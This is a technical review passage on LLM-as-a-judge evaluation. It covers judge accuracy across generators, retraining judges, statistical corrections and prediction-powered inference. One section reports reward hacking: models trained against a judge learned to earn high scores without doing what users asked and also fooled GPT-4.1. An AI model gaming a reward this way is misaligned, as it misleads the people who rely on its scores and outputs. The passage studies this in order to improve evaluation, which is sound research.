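A judge's accuracy can change even when the subject and answer format stay the same, because each generator has its own style and typical mistakes. For example, Zhou and colleagues found that judges catch fewer of the mistakes that strong generators make.

A judge's true negative rate (TNR), the share of wrong solutions it rejects, can fall just because the mix of mistakes changes. Suppose a judge catches 95% of crude mistakes, such as a solution that contradicts itself, but only 30% of subtle ones, such as an overlooked case. If 80% of an older generator's wrong solutions contain crude mistakes and the rest contain subtle ones, the judge's TNR is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.82. If only 30% of a newer generator's wrong solutions contain crude mistakes, the TNR is about 0.50. The judge still catches each kind of mistake as often as before, but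 anyone relying on the old figure would greatly overestimate how many of the newer generator's wrong solutions it rejects.

The share of correct solutions that a judge accepts can also change with the model that wrote them. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found this even for the rule-based Math-Verify, which accepted 92% of the correct answers from two reasoning models, a noticeably lower share than for weaker models. Stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers are often more complicated to write down and match.

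### Judges trained on older solutions

Singh and colleagues tested whether a judge trained on the solutions of older models can judge those of newer ones. They sorted nine open models from 2024 and early 2025 into four weak and five strong generators by how often a single attempt was correct. On DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems, the weak generators were right 17% to 26% of the time and the strong ones 42% to 50%. The models split the same way on MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 fields.

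Each generator answered every question 20 times, and the researchers paired a correct solution with an incorrect one from the same generator. This limited the study to questions that a generator got right on some attempts but not all. The weak and strong test sets used the same questions, and every pair had one correct solution, so neither harder questions nor a different share of correct solutions can explain a difference in accuracy between the sets.

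The judges started from Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 24B, and none of them judged its own solutions. GPT-4o wrote the example judgments for training, which followed three recipes:

- supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates judgments that reached the right verdict
- direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns to prefer a judgment with the right verdict to one with the wrong verdict
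- both at once

The table shows results for the combined recipe on DeepScaleR questions that were not in the training data. "Weak" and "strong" refer to the generators, not to whether a solution is correct. As in *JudgeBench*, a judge had to pick the correct solution in both orders, so random guessing scores 25%.

| Accuracy (%) | Untrained: weak | Untrained: strong | Trained on weak: weak | Trained on weak: strong | Trained on strong: weak | Trained on strong: strong |
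|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8 | 27.8 | 58.5 | 55.3 | 57.6 | 59.3 |
| Ministral 8B | 33.8 | 29.1 | 56.7 | 53.3 | 58.8 | 60.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 40.8 | 38.0 | 71.4 | 65.2 | 68.5 | 71.1 |

Singh and colleagues define four measures, each the difference between two of these accuracies. The ranges below cover all the recipes and base models, except that there are no MMLU-Pro results for Llama.

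| Measure | What it compares | Llama, combined recipe | Range, DeepScaleR | Range, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureProof | Judge trained on weak: accuracy on strong minus accuracy on weak | −3.2 | −6.2 to −0.9 | −1.8 to −0.1 |
| RefreshAdvantage | Accuracy on strong: judge trained on strong minus judge trained on weak | +4.0 | +0.3 to +7.6 | +1.3 to +4.4 |
| BackCompatibility | Accuracy on weak: judge trained on strong minus judge trained on weak | −0.9 | −3.3 to +2.1 | −0.2 to +1.4 |
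| CompatibilityShift | Judge trained on strong: accuracy on weak minus accuracy on strong | −1.7 | −3.4 to +1.9 | −2.0 to −0.4 |

Every judge trained on solutions from older, weak generators was less accurate on solutions from newer, strong ones, and retraining on the newer solutions always helped. Retraining lowered accuracy on the older solutions only slightly, and sometimes raised it. The newer solutions are therefore the better choice when only one set can be used for training.

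Each test set has 2,500 pairs, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about one point, and the smallest of these differences mean little. According to the paper's table of accuracies, the 7.6-point gain came from Ministral 8B with the combined recipe, although the paper elsewhere credits it to Mistral Small. The paper also says that larger judges gain more from retraining with DPO, but size made no clear difference with DPO alone on DeepScaleR, where Mistral Small gained 4.4 points, Ministral 4.3 and Llama 7.0.

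### Whether the training data is to blame

Singh and colleagues interpret the negative FutureProof values as a failure to generalise to stronger models, although the untrained models, which appear only in the appendix, also did worse on solutions from strong generators. On DeepScaleR, the untrained models lost 2.7 to 4.7 points, with an average of 3.5, compared with an average of 3.6 for the judges trained on weak generators. On MMLU-Pro, the average losses were 1.4 points for untrained models and 0.9 for trained ones.

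The untrained models had no judge training that could have gone out of date, so most of the loss seems to come from strong generators' solutions being harder to judge, whatever the judge was trained on. RefreshAdvantage is better evidence that training data matters, because it compares two judges on the same pairs. In eight of nine cases, judges trained on strong generators were more accurate on solutions from strong generators than on solutions from weak ones, so this training can outweigh the extra difficulty.

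These untrained models count as prompted judges here, but they are poor ones, and two scored only slightly above random guessing. The study reports no results for a capable prompted judge, not even GPT-4o, which wrote the training judgments. It does suggest that a prompted judge can lose accuracy when a stronger model writes the solutions, but we can't determine how many points a current frontier model would lose from a figure measured on last year's generators.

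### Updating a judge instead of retraining it

Retraining a judge from scratch for every new generation of models is expensive. Singh and colleagues also tried continual training, giving the DPO judges trained on weak generators a little more training on strong ones. The results are again for DeepScaleR questions outside the training data.

| Accuracy (%), weak / strong | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B | Mistral Small 24B |
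|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on weak | 39.4 / 33.9 | 56.4 / 54.9 | 68.6 / 65.4 |
| Trained on weak, then updated on strong | 40.1 / 37.2 | 55.3 / 54.8 | 66.8 / 66.1 |
| Trained on strong from scratch | 39.6 / 40.9 | 57.2 / 59.2 | 66.3 / 69.7 |

The paper concludes that updating largely removes the advantage of retraining from scratch, but in its own results the updated judges were still 3.7 to 4.3 points less accurate on strong generators than the retrained ones. The chart behind the conclusion seems to plot the wrong difference. Its values of 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 match the amounts by which the update improved the three judges, not the remaining advantage of retraining.

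Updating also narrowed the gap between the judges' accuracy on weak and strong generators, which the paper presents as a benefit. For Ministral and Mistral Small, the gap narrowed mainly because they got worse on the weak generators. Only Llama clearly benefited. The update was short, about 1,000 training steps compared with 2,800 for a judge trained from scratch, and a longer one might work better.

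### Questions a judge has already seen

The update did help all three judges, by 2.5 to 3.3 points, when strong generators wrote new solutions to questions from the training set. Ministral and Mistral Small may therefore have learned more about those questions than about judging strong generators.

The study's main judges were also generally less accurate on questions they had not been trained on. Singh and colleagues tested each judge on new solutions to questions from its training set and on solutions to questions outside it. On DeepScaleR, accuracy was lower on the unseen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons. The largest drop was 10.2 points, from 81.3% to 71.1%, for Mistral Small trained on strong generators with the combined recipe. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy dropped by about 1 to 4.5 points.

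Training seems to be the cause here. The untrained models' accuracy on DeepScaleR differed by at most 1.7 points between the two sets of questions, so the unseen questions weren't much harder.

A judge trained on a question may have learned its answer, which would work like a hidden reference. Singh and colleagues recommend exposing judges to the questions they are likely to evaluate. For a fixed benchmark with an answer key, putting the reference answer in the prompt is simpler.

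Prompted judges may have a similar advantage on well-known problems, since their training text probably includes many published solutions. If so, validating a judge on old olympiad problems will overstate its accuracy on new ones. The study didn't test this. Using recent or unpublished problems for validation would guard against it.

### Solutions by people and by models

Many studies validate a judge on work by people and then use it to grade work by models. A study of German law exams shows how risky this can be. These exams resemble proof problems because graders mark the whole argument. The candidate has to identify the relevant legal rule, state its conditions and show that the facts meet each one.

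*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) collected three solutions to each of 15 cases. One person wrote the first without AI, another wrote the second with access to any AI model, and a language model wrote the third alone. Three reviewers from a pool of only five graded each solution out of 100 without knowing its origin. Their highest and lowest grades for the same solution differed by 24 points on average. The main judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, used the same marking scheme and also saw an expert's reference solution.

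To decide whether the judge could stand in for a reviewer, Nagl and colleagues used a test from Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It works as follows:

1. Leave out one reviewer and look at the grades that the others gave the same solutions.
2. For each solution, check whether the judge's grade or the omitted reviewer's is closer to those grades.
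3. Compare how often each was at least as close as the other, after subtracting an allowance from the reviewer's share because people cost more. Here the allowance was 15 percentage points.
4. If the judge's share is still significantly higher, it wins against that reviewer.
5. Repeat for every reviewer. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

If the omitted reviewer gave a solution 50 points, the other two gave it 62 and 66, and the judge gave it 60, the judge is closer to the other two. The allowance makes the test fairly lenient, since with no ties and enough solutions, a judge can win even if it is closer on only 43% of them.

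| GPT-5.4 Mini | 30 human-written solutions | 15 model-written solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the reviewers' average | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Agreement on pass or fail (κ) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| At least as close as the omitted reviewer, on average | 62% | 41% |
| Wins against reviewers | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

GPT-5.4 Mini passed as a judge of human-written solutions but failed on model-written ones. The result was the same when its grades were compared with those of the person who wrote the case. The reviewers agreed with one another about as much on model-written solutions as on those written by people without AI, so unreliable human grades don't explain the failure.

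The drop from three wins to none exaggerates the difference, however. Each reviewer had graded only 7 to 11 of the model-written solutions, and with so few, a judge has to be closer almost every time to win. Claude Opus 4.7's wins fell from three to one, even though the share of solutions on which it was at least as close as the omitted reviewer rose from 54% for human-written solutions to 64% for model-written ones. It didn't win against one reviewer despite being at least as close on seven of nine solutions.

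The passing result on human-written solutions is also uncertain. Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 examples, and *AltRA-Test* (2026), a newer test for cases where different people grade different items, often needs about 100. Nagl and colleagues report a 95% interval of 0.15 to 0.95 for GPT-5.4 Mini's share of wins and call the result promising but not established. In addition, half of the solutions described as human-written came from people who could use AI.

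By the other measures, GPT-5.4 Mini still seems to have been less reliable on model-written solutions, which is a problem because the benchmark uses it to rank 12 models. The ranking hardly changed when any of five other judges was used instead, but that is reassuring only if the judges don't make the same mistakes.

Comparisons between people and models depend more on the choice of judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded human-written solutions 6.8 points higher than the reviewers did and model-written ones 18.2 points higher, so using it as the judge would give models an unearned advantage of about 11 points over people. Four other judges also favoured model-written solutions, by 3 to 8 points.

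GPT-5.4 Mini was the exception, with an average error within half a point of zero for both groups. It could misgrade individual solutions and still get a group's average about right. Only 15 solutions were written by models, so the margin of error on that group's average is about nine points.

### When the judge supplies the training reward

The generators discussed so far were not trained using the judge's verdicts. In reinforcement learning with a judge, the generator writes several solutions, the judge accepts some of them, and training makes solutions like the accepted ones more likely. A wrong solution that the judge accepts earns the same reward as a correct one. If these wrong solutions are easier for the generator to produce than correct ones, training will move it towards them.

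This is a response shift that the judge itself causes. Suppose 40% of a generator's solutions are initially correct, and the judge's TPR and TNR are both 0.95, so it accepts 41% of all solutions. Later, only 35% are correct. The judge hasn't changed, but its TNR has fallen to 0.40 because most of the wrong solutions are now of a kind that it accepts. It now accepts 72% of all solutions, so the reward has risen by 31 points while the share of correct solutions has fallen by 5.

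*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) gives the same explanation. An optimiser tends towards cases where the judge's scores don't match performance on the real task, because high scores are easiest to get there.

Huang and colleagues observed this in maths when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR problems, using a model to check only the answers that Math-Verify had rejected. At regular intervals, they had GPT-4o mark the answers to 1,000 training questions as an outside check on the reward.

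A small judge can supply a useful reward. With an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model as the judge, the reward stayed close to GPT-4o's verdicts. The generator averaged 57.3% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 55.0% when Math-Verify alone supplied the reward.

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned this judge to make it more accurate. Among the answers that Math-Verify had rejected, the share of correct ones it recognised rose from 49% to 62%, and its precision rose from 68% to 73%. But it worked less well as a source of rewards. After about 450 training steps the reward jumped, while the share of answers that GPT-4o accepted later fell steeply and accuracy on the benchmarks collapsed. Even the best version of the generator from that run scored only 55.6%.

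GPT-4o is also a judge, and people checked its labels (κ of 0.93) on answers from ordinary models, not from a generator trained against a verifier. But the fall in benchmark accuracy makes it unlikely that GPT-4o was simply mistaken.

Fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect. With a 3-billion-parameter xVerify model, which gives its verdict without reasoning first, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. Direct tests also found weaknesses in the untrained judge that the generator hadn't exploited. Huang and colleagues suspect that the generator wasn't capable enough to find them, though a stronger one might be.

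Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found similar drift on open-ended requests, which have no reference answer, in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models to imitate the scores of GPT-OSS-120B, their "gold-standard" judge. Some of these models gave a score directly and others reasoned first. The team then used the scores from both kinds as rewards to train smaller models. With the direct judges, the reward kept rising while the score from GPT-OSS-120B fell.

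With the reasoning judges, the gold-standard score rose too, but when the researchers read the responses, they found that the generator had learned to get high scores without doing what users asked. The same strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, the usual judge for a popular benchmark. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons and ranked above much stronger models.

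Huang and colleagues recommend verifiers that don't reason before the verdict, while the second study seems to suggest that reasoning judges are safer. But the studies used very different tasks, and the reasoning judges' better results in the second were partly illusory. Both studies found that accuracy on a fixed test set poorly predicted how well a judge would hold up in training. Such a test set contains few of the solutions a generator will produce after training against the judge.

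Rewriting the judge's prompt may not help much either. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes six attempts to improve a judge of code quality, tested on 54 expert-labelled projects. Stricter definitions and extra checks made little difference. The only clear gain came from having the judge write its explanation before the score, which raised exact agreement with the experts by 9.3 percentage points to 52%, a gain of five projects. This was again a fixed test, so it doesn't show whether the improved judge would be harder to exploit.

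### Why the same judge cannot measure the improvement

If the judge that supplied the reward also measures whether training improved the generator, its verdicts can't separate real progress from solutions that exploit its errors. The judge accepts more solutions if training makes more of them correct, but also if training lowers the judge's TNR. In the invented example above, the same judge would measure an improvement from 41% to 72%.

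Testing a generator on new questions doesn't show whether it has learned to exploit the judge if the same judge scores the answers. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) tracks progress this way, on questions held out from training. Rising scores show that the generator hasn't just memorised the training questions, but a habit that exploits the judge would also work on new ones. The paper acknowledges that it has not yet compared the judge with people or with other judges.

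*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) tried to train a maths model to solve problems in more varied ways, using a Qwen judge to reward solutions that took different approaches. A GPT judge that played no part in training also measured the variety. GPT reported more variety than Qwen for models that had not been trained on Qwen's reward, but less for every model that had. The trained models had apparently learned to write solutions that Qwen rated as different, while the real variety of approaches, as measured by GPT, shrank.

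A second judge from the same family as the training judge is only a partial check. Related models often make the same mistakes and tend to score each other's solutions too generously, so a generator that has learned to exploit one may also exploit the other. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), either Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B supplies the training reward, and GPT-OSS-120B scores the results. GPT-OSS-120B is a reasonable outside check on the runs that used Qwen, but a weaker one on the runs that used GPT-OSS-20B, since it is a larger version of that judge.

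Models from different developers can also be connected through training. Liu, Yu and colleagues' training judges were Qwen models trained to imitate GPT-OSS-120B, the OpenAI model that then scored the results. GPT-4.1, which was also fooled, is an OpenAI model too. When choosing a judge for the final measurement, it is therefore worth checking both who built the training judge and which model supplied its labels.

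*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns that the problem may grow when the judge is trained alongside the generator. The two can adapt to each other and appear to improve while their performance by any independent standard stays flat or falls.

If people mark a sample of solutions to provide that standard, they need a fresh sample each time, because solutions from the start of the run won't contain the mistakes the generator has since learned to make.

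## Correcting scores for judge errors

A judge-based score is the share of solutions the judge accepted. Anyone who knows the judge's error rates can use that share to estimate the generator's true accuracy.

Let p be the true accuracy and q the observed score. Correct solutions make up a share p of the total, and the judge accepts a share TPR of them. Incorrect solutions make up the remaining 1 − p, and the judge accepts a share 1 − TNR of those. Therefore

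q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR)

Solving for p gives the corrected estimate:

p = (q + TNR − 1) ÷ (TPR + TNR − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They point out that uncorrected scores overstate the accuracy of weak generators and understate that of strong ones. With a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7, the observed score is too high if the true accuracy is below 0.75 and too low if it is above.

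The correction relies on a sample of solutions that people have labelled correct or incorrect. It assumes that the labels are right, that the judge does better than chance (TPR + TNR > 1), and that the judge has the same TPR and TNR on the sample as on the solutions being scored. The share of correct solutions can differ between the two sets.

### An example with outdated rates

Suppose a team corrects a model's score using a judge's true positive and true negative rates measured on a weaker model's solutions. The stronger model makes subtler errors, so the judge catches a smaller share of them.

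| | Older model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| TPR | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| TNR | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Observed score | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Corrected with the older model's rates | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Corrected with the model's own rates | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The correction recovers the older model's true score, but it raises the stronger model's score from five points too high to almost nine points too high. The observed scores happened to differ by the true gap of 20 points, whereas the corrected scores differ by 29.

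*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives a formula for this error:

error = [p × (change in TPR) − (1 − p) × (change in TNR)] ÷ (old TPR + old TNR − 1)

Here it is (0.3 × 0.2) ÷ 0.7, or 0.086. The division makes the error larger when the judge was poor to begin with.

The same paper shows how badly this can fail with real models. Mistral Large judged the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro questions without seeing their final answers. The labelled sample was a random third of the questions. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

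| | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Observed scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Both corrected with Qwen's rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Each corrected with its own rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Prediction-powered inference | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) |

In biology, Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct solutions but 75% of Gemma's, though some of the rejections may have been for faulty reasoning. Correcting both models' scores with Qwen's rates put the better model 33 points behind, with an interval far from the true gap. Using Gemma's own rates for Gemma removed this false confidence, but the judge was so close to chance on Gemma's solutions that the resulting interval was too wide to be useful.

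In maths, the difference in TPR + TNR between the two models was not statistically significant, yet using the same rates for both turned a near tie into a nine-point lead for Qwen. Failing to detect a difference in the rates is therefore weak evidence that the models can share them.

### How uncertain rates widen the interval

The measured TPR and TNR are themselves estimates. If n is the number of solutions judged, and the labelled sample has m₀ incorrect and m₁ correct solutions, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected estimate as approximately

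[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀ + p² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] ÷ (TPR + TNR − 1)²

(Their full interval adds small adjustments that make it more reliable for small samples.)

For the older model in the example, suppose the judge marks 10,000 solutions and people label 100 correct and 100 incorrect ones. The corrected estimate of 0.50 then has a 95% interval from 0.43 to 0.57. The labelled sample accounts for 96% of the variance, so having the judge mark a million more solutions would barely narrow the interval. An interval that ignored the judge's errors would run from 0.54 to 0.56 and miss the true value.

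The denominator also roughly doubles the variance for this judge, but it would multiply the variance by 25 for a judge whose TPR and TNR are both 0.6.

Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 0.1 wide. That case is unusually favourable because the observed score of 0.3 equals the judge's false acceptance rate, so the corrected estimate is zero and the half of the interval below zero is cut off. Even then, their formula seems to require about 360 labels. With the same judge and an observed score of 0.5, an interval that narrow would require almost 900.

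They also suggest dividing the labels unevenly between correct and incorrect solutions. If most solutions are wrong, errors in the TNR affect the corrected score more, so more of the labels should go to incorrect solutions. However, nobody knows which solutions are incorrect before marking them. Using solutions that were labelled earlier avoids this problem, but the rates estimated from them may be out of date.

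Someone with 200 labelled solutions could also skip the judge and report the share that are correct. In the example, that gives the same interval, 0.43 to 0.57, so the judge and the correction add nothing. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction does better than labels alone. If TPR and TNR are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 even in the most favourable case, a generator that is right half the time. If both are 0.9, the generator's true accuracy must lie between about 0.17 and 0.83. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot preferences from Chatbot Arena met the condition, although GPT-4.1 mini did on an easier benchmark.

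### Fresh labels for each subject and generator

The most direct remedy for outdated rates is to measure them again whenever the subject or the generator changes. Qualified people must then mark a random sample of the new solutions, which becomes expensive with many models and subjects. Labelling 200 solutions for each of 12 models in each of four subjects would require 9,600 labels and cost $40,000, assuming five minutes per label and $50 an hour.

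The judge's error rates can also differ within one generator's solutions, for example between short and long ones. Lee and colleagues suggest correcting each group separately and combining the results, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a similar variant of its own method. Every extra group needs its own labels. To test only whether a model passes a required standard, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the estimated rates in a statistical test that controls the risk of false alarms.

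### Prediction-powered inference

Fresh labels contain more information than the correction formula uses. The formula takes the judge's error rates from them but ignores how many of the labelled solutions were correct. Prediction-powered inference uses both. It takes the judge's score on a large set of unlabelled solutions and subtracts the amount by which the judge overstated accuracy on the labelled sample:

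estimate = judge's score on unlabelled solutions − (judge's score on labelled solutions − true share correct among them)

Suppose people label 200 of the stronger model's solutions and find 72% correct, while the judge accepts 77% of the same solutions, overstating accuracy by five points. If the judge accepts 75% of the other solutions, subtracting those five points gives an estimate of 70%. The judge's lower acceptance rate on the other solutions suggests that the labelled sample was slightly easier than the rest.

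A poor judge can add more noise than information. A tuned version of the method therefore gives its verdicts a weight, λ:

estimate = true share correct in the labelled sample + λ × (judge's score on unlabelled solutions − judge's score on labelled solutions)

Setting λ = 1 gives the basic method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. The best λ depends on how closely the verdicts track the truth. For the stronger model it is about 0.56, which gives an estimate of 71%.

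The following table compares the methods on the older model, again with 10,000 verdicts and 200 labels.

| | Estimate (true value 0.50) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Observed score | 0.55 | 0.54 to 0.56 |
| Correction formula | 0.50 | 0.43 to 0.57 |
| Human labels alone | 0.50 | 0.43 to 0.57 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.55 |

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that in large samples even the basic method is more precise than the correction formula unless the judge is perfect. No standard estimator does better than the tuned version when verdicts are simply "correct" or "incorrect". They also tested the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and a tenth of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with the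 tuned method and 0.76 to 0.96 with the correction formula.

That is a large improvement over the formula, but it doesn't show that the judges were useful. A tenth of the votes is only 41 to 49 labels per comparison, and by the usual formula those labels alone would give intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. The judges were weak, with TPR + TNR between 1.14 and 1.46, and the tuned method can only limit the harm from a weak judge.

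This also explains the biology result for Gemma and Qwen. The judge was near chance on Gemma's solutions, so the method relied mostly on the labels for 239 questions. It correctly ranked Gemma above Qwen but overstated the lead, presumably because those questions happened to favour Gemma.

Prediction-powered inference requires people to label a random sample of the solutions being scored. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) treats it as known that the method fails without a random sample, for instance if experts skip the solutions hardest to mark. The method also can't safely reuse labels from another generator, even if the judge's TPR and TNR stay the same. In the example, the judge overstated the older model's accuracy by five points. If the judge's TNR had stayed at 0.8, the stronger model's observed score would have been 0.69. Subtracting five points would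 give 0.64, while the correction formula would give the right answer, 0.70. The formula is therefore better for old labels if the rates are stable, and prediction-powered inference is better for fresh ones.

### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, asked how much any method of this kind could achieve. They show that if r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, m labels combined with unlimited verdicts are worth at most

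m ÷ (1 − r²)

labels without a judge. They then prove that r² is at most 0.5 when the judge is no better than the model it judges. In that case, a judge can at best halve the number of labels needed. The result holds under these conditions:

- Labels and verdicts are either "correct" or "incorrect", and the aim is to estimate a generator's average accuracy.
- People label a random sample of that generator's solutions.
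- The method is unbiased and doesn't use information about which questions are hard.
- The judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the generator is correct.

The last condition means that accepting every solution would be at least as accurate as using the judge. For example, if a generator is right 90% of the time, a judge with a TPR of 0.94 and a TNR of 0.54 is also right 90% of the time. Its verdicts carry so little information about which solutions are wrong that combining them with 200 labels is only as useful as having about 255 labels.

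A judge can agree with the true labels often without reducing the number of solutions that must be labelled. This generator gets 90% of its solutions right, so a judge that accepted 90% of them at random would report exactly the right score and agree with the true labels 82% of the time. But its verdicts would be unrelated to correctness, so confirming the score would take as many labelled solutions as it would without the judge.

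Dorner and colleagues found that the best possible saving in their experiments was often well below a factor of two. It exceeded two on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and it never reached two on chatbot comparisons judged by GPT-4. Having the judge give a probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict helped somewhat, but they also proved a similar limit for prediction-powered inference with probabilities.

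The strongest objections to applying the theorem widely come from the paper itself. Judging may be much easier than solving, and the judge can then be right more often than the generator. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the generator, the limit rises from two to four. A judge that compares final answers with a reference can do far better. If its TPR and TNR are both 0.99 and the generator is right half the time, 200 labels would be worth about 5,000. The limit matters most when a judge without reference answers grades new models on hard problems, which are also the most expensive to label.

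Dorner and colleagues also note that people could sample more efficiently, for instance by dividing the questions into groups. The limit still applies within any group that meets the conditions, and in their tests, using a judge with grouping rarely reduced the number of labels needed by more than half.

### Replacing labels with more judges

Some methods need no human labels. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) estimates error rates from the pattern of agreement among several imperfect measurements. The method assumes that the measurements' errors are independent, given the true answer and the recorded features of the item. If three judges tend to accept the same coherent but wrong solution, the method will count their shared error as evidence that the solution is correct.

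Judges in a larger panel can still make the same errors. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that a panel of 32 models provided only about two effective votes on tasks that ask whether one sentence follows from another. The number could differ for maths, but the judges of olympiad proofs also shared many errors.

### Abstention on uncertain cases

A judge can also abstain when its uncertainty is high and leave the solution for a person to mark. This requires a measure of uncertainty that is higher for wrong verdicts than for right ones, and enough people to mark the solutions on which the judge abstains.

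Dropping the uncertain cases biases the score. Suppose a judge abstains on 20% of solutions and grades the rest without error. If 30% of the solutions it abstains on and 60% of those it grades are correct, the score without the uncertain cases is 60%, but the true accuracy is 54%. Dorner and colleagues warn that this can distort comparisons when how often the judge abstains depends on the generator's performance.

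If people label all the uncertain cases, the remaining errors are the judge's confident mistakes. A coherent solution with one early error may not make the judge uncertain, so people also need to label a random sample of the confident verdicts. They then have to weight the two groups by size, because pooling the labels as one random sample would break the main assumption of prediction-powered inference. Chen and colleagues describe an extension that weights each label by the known chance that people would select that solution, which lets a team concentrate its labels on doubtful cases without biasing the result.

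### What a paper should report about its judge

Many papers report only a judge's agreement with people, which is weak evidence that its scores are right. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with people 95% of the time on every model is guaranteed to rank two models correctly only if they are more than ten points apart, because its errors could raise one model's score by five points and lower the other's by five.

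A single accuracy figure isn't enough. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, judges that were better at detecting invented facts tended to be worse at detecting omissions (a correlation of −0.86). Li and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy separately for each condition, with an interval.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* has a checklist for reporting scores, which asks for the judge's error rates, the design of the labelled sample and the method of correction. Combined with the problems described above, it suggests that a paper should report:

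- the exact version of the judge, its prompt and settings, and whether it saw a reference
- which meaning of "correct" the judge and the labels use
- how many solutions from each generator the judge accepted, rejected, abstained on or failed to give a readable verdict on
- who labelled the sample, how they chose the solutions, and which generators and subjects the solutions came from
- the TPR and TNR for each generator and subject, with intervals and the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions behind them
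- whether the final scores are corrected, by which method, and whether different generators share the same rates
- which sources of uncertainty the intervals include, and whether comparisons between generators use the same questions

If the rates are poor or differ between generators, the same paper advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing whichever correction gives the best result.

For the stronger model in the example, a paper could briefly report the essential numbers: the judge accepted 7,500 of 10,000 solutions and, in a random sample of 200 other solutions, accepted 126 of the 140 correct ones and 24 of the 60 incorrect ones. From these counts, a reader can calculate the TPR of 0.9, the TNR of 0.6 and the corrected accuracy of 0.70, with a 95% interval of about 0.65 to 0.75 from prediction-powered inference.
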